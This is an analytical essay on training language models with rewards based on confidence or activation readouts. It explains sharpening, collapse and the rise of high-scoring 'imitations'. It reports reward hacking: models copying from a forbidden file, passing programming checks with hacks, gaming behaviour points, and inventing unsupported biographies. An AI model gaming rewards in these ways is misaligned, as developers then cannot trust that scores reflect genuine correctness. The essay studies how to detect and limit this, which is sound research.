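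Confidence can also become less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), training on self-certainty, a measure of confidence, raised the scores of both correct and incorrect programs and narrowed the gap between them. After such training, confidence would be a less reliable guide for a developer deciding which programs to trust.

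### What sharpening explains

He and colleagues attribute the early gains to sharpening, in which training makes the model's most common answer to each problem even more common. They prove that under the majority reward, the probability of that answer approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely.

Suppose that on 70% of problems a model gives the correct answer half the time and each wrong answer less often. On the other 30%, it gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 41%. Complete sharpening, which makes the model always give its most common answer to each problem, raises accuracy to 70%, although the model hasn't learned to solve any new kind of problem. If only 20% of problems were in the first group, sharpening would lower accuracy from 26% to 20%.

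He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. For 22 of them, the correctness of the model's answer didn't change, and the model only became more confident. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct during training, even though the model's default answer was wrong at first.

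Sharpening each problem separately can't explain a fall to zero, because accuracy in the example would settle at 70%. A collapse requires updates on some problems to worsen the answers to others, for instance by teaching the model a template that scores well on any question. The effect of training set size fits this explanation. Over 600 steps, models trained on 512 or more problems collapsed, while those trained on 128 or fewer didn't. With few problems, a model can raise its confidence by memorizing an answer to each, so it may be less likely to learn a general trick.

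He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong, and accuracy on other math problems still improved. So an accuracy gain doesn't prove that the reward picked out correct answers in training.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses control runs with random rewards to measure how much a starting model can improve without any information about correctness. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, random rewards did worse than confidence, which suggests that confidence carried useful information there. When Fel and colleagues replaced their readout with a random direction, the model learned to open the forbidden file just as it did without a penalty. The reduction in cheating with the original readout therefore depended on what that readout detected.

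### How a rise turns into a fall

A simple model shows when a reward for a reading increases the concept. Suppose the reading of each text is fixed, and training multiplies the probability of each output x by a factor that grows with its reading r(x). After an amount of training t,

p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)).

Let g be the share of genuine outputs, r_g their average reading and r̄ the average over all outputs. Differentiating gives

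dg/dt = g · (r_g − r̄).

Genuine outputs become more common only while their readings are above average. As training raises the average, they can lose that advantage.

In this invented example, genuine outputs have a reading of 0.8 and start as 30% of all outputs. Imitations have a reading of 1.0 but start as only 0.1%. The remaining outputs have a reading of 0.2.

| Amount of training t | Genuine outputs | Imitations | Average reading |
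|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.8% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 97% | 2.4% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 85% | 15% | 0.83 |
| 30 | 43% | 57% | 0.91 |
| 40 | 9% | 91% | 0.98 |

The share of genuine outputs peaks when the average reading reaches 0.8, the reading of a genuine output. The reward rises steadily throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward would miss the peak. The developer could tell when to stop by independently checking a sample of outputs and comparing the readings of the genuine ones with the overall average.

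The imitations overtake the genuine outputs at

t = ln(g₀/m₀) / (r_m − r_g),

where g₀ and m₀ are the two starting shares and r_m is the reading of an imitation. Here that is ln(300)/0.2, or about 29. Making the imitations ten times rarer delays this only to t = 40, while halving their advantage in the reading delays it to t = 57. Rarity buys some time, but an accurate readout buys more.

The distribution given earlier for training with a KL penalty of strength β is the same as this one at t = 1/β. A penalty of β = 0.1 would therefore stop the example at t = 10, near its peak. Yeung and Ramaswamy used β = 0.001, which would correspond to t = 1,000.

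Their first run doesn't fit the formula well. The probe ranked correct answers far above wrong ones at the start, so correct answers should have become more common for a while. But the program's score rose only from 0.572 to 0.582 by step 20, and by step 30 it had fallen to 0.525, while the average reading was still 0.55. The model had already trained for 100 steps on the program's score, which may have left few easy gains. The formula also treats outputs as independent, but in a real network an update that favors one text changes the probabilities of others.

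The second run is closer to what the formula predicts when imitations are already common. At step 0, its average reading was 0.17 above the program's score, while the first run's was 0.12 below. This suggests that the probe, which the researchers had fitted to the other model, already overrated many wrong answers. Accuracy fell immediately in the second run but held up for about 30 steps in the first. The starting models also differed in other ways, so two runs can't show whether the formula explains the difference.

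*CriticHack* (2026) gives a better example of failures that were common from the start. It trained a robot policy to open a drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a separate network that judges images. Before training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% failed because the robot acted on the wrong object. Training on Robometer's reward increased both rates. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged, so the robot could have improved without more of these failures. Policies trained on Robometer had about the same KL divergence from the original policy as policies trained on rewards that didn't increase these failures, so a developer couldn't have spotted the problem from the size of the divergence.

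### Genuine outputs have to turn up in the samples

A policy gradient can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. If each answer has a probability p of being genuine, a group of n answers contains at least one genuine answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 8, that is 7.7%.

When all eight answers in a group are equally wrong, an exact check gives them the same score, so they produce no update. A readout of the model's own activations usually gives them different readings, so training reinforces the wrong answer with the highest reading. On problems the model can't solve, this kind of reward therefore only trains the model to make its answers resemble correct ones.

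The favorable experiments gave the model an alternative behavior it could learn. In the puzzles that Fel and colleagues used, the prompt contained an interval and the target was always its lowest number, so the model could earn the full reward legitimately once it learned this pattern. Prasad and colleagues' hallucination training let the model retract a claim when it lacked the correct fact.

A model rewarded for factual support needs a similar option. If it knows nothing about an obscure chemist, it can't write a supported biography, but it can admit this or look the person up. If the readout scores that admission low, or if the model has no search tool, an invented biography may be the highest-scoring output available.

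### Checks that fail on different outputs

Adding another reward to the reading doesn't necessarily limit imitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that added points for desirable behavior to points for correct answers. The model gained more behavior points without answering more questions correctly, and by step 1,302 the total was still rising while accuracy fell. It proposes giving behavior points only when the answer is correct, which is the same idea as Yeung and Ramaswamy's multiplication.

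Adding a readout reward to a task reward can work when each catches failures the other misses. In Fel and colleagues' puzzles, the task reward was the same for honest solutions and for solutions copied from the forbidden file, and the readout was fitted to detect the copying. An attempt that neither copied nor solved the puzzle would score well on the readout but earn no task reward, so only honest solving did well on both. In their harmfulness experiments, the reading was the whole reward, and only a KL penalty restrained it. The Mistral model trained on a frozen copy's readings then answered 67% of safe prompts not used to select the checkpoint, down from 91% before training.

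The arrangement fails if the same outputs get past both rewards. In Wong and colleagues' programming experiments, many hacks did so even before the encoding drifted.

Even a crude check can help if it excludes the easiest way to imitate the concept. Lu and colleagues' method rewards an answer only if it beats most other answers to the same problem at several levels of confidence. It also ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens, which excludes the short templates that self-certainty tends to produce. The final Qwen3-1.7B model averaged 45.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 39.2% before training and 43.5% for the best checkpoint trained on plain self-certainty. Making fewer updates wasn't enough on its own, because accuracy still fell from 72.7% to 15.1% when they trained on plain self-certainty and discarded 40% of the answers at random. The run with the new method lasted only 115 steps, though,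 so the model might still collapse with longer training.

Checking every output exactly would prevent most imitation, but it would also remove the savings from using the readout. Checking a random fraction f of the outputs might be enough. If an imitation earns nothing when the check catches it, its average reward is (1 − f)·r_m. In the example above, with readings of 1.0 for imitations and 0.8 for genuine outputs, this average falls below the genuine reward once f exceeds 20%. If the developer also subtracts 1 point for each imitation caught, the average is 1 − 2f, and checking a little over 10% is enough.

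None of these experiments tried random checks, and the calculation assumes the check catches every imitation it examines. Suppose the check always accepts one kind of imitation, such as a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't make. That kind keeps its full reward of 1.0 however many outputs the developer checks, and training will make it more common. A second grader that only checks that the cited paper exists would accept the same citations, so the developer needs one that checks the claim against the paper.
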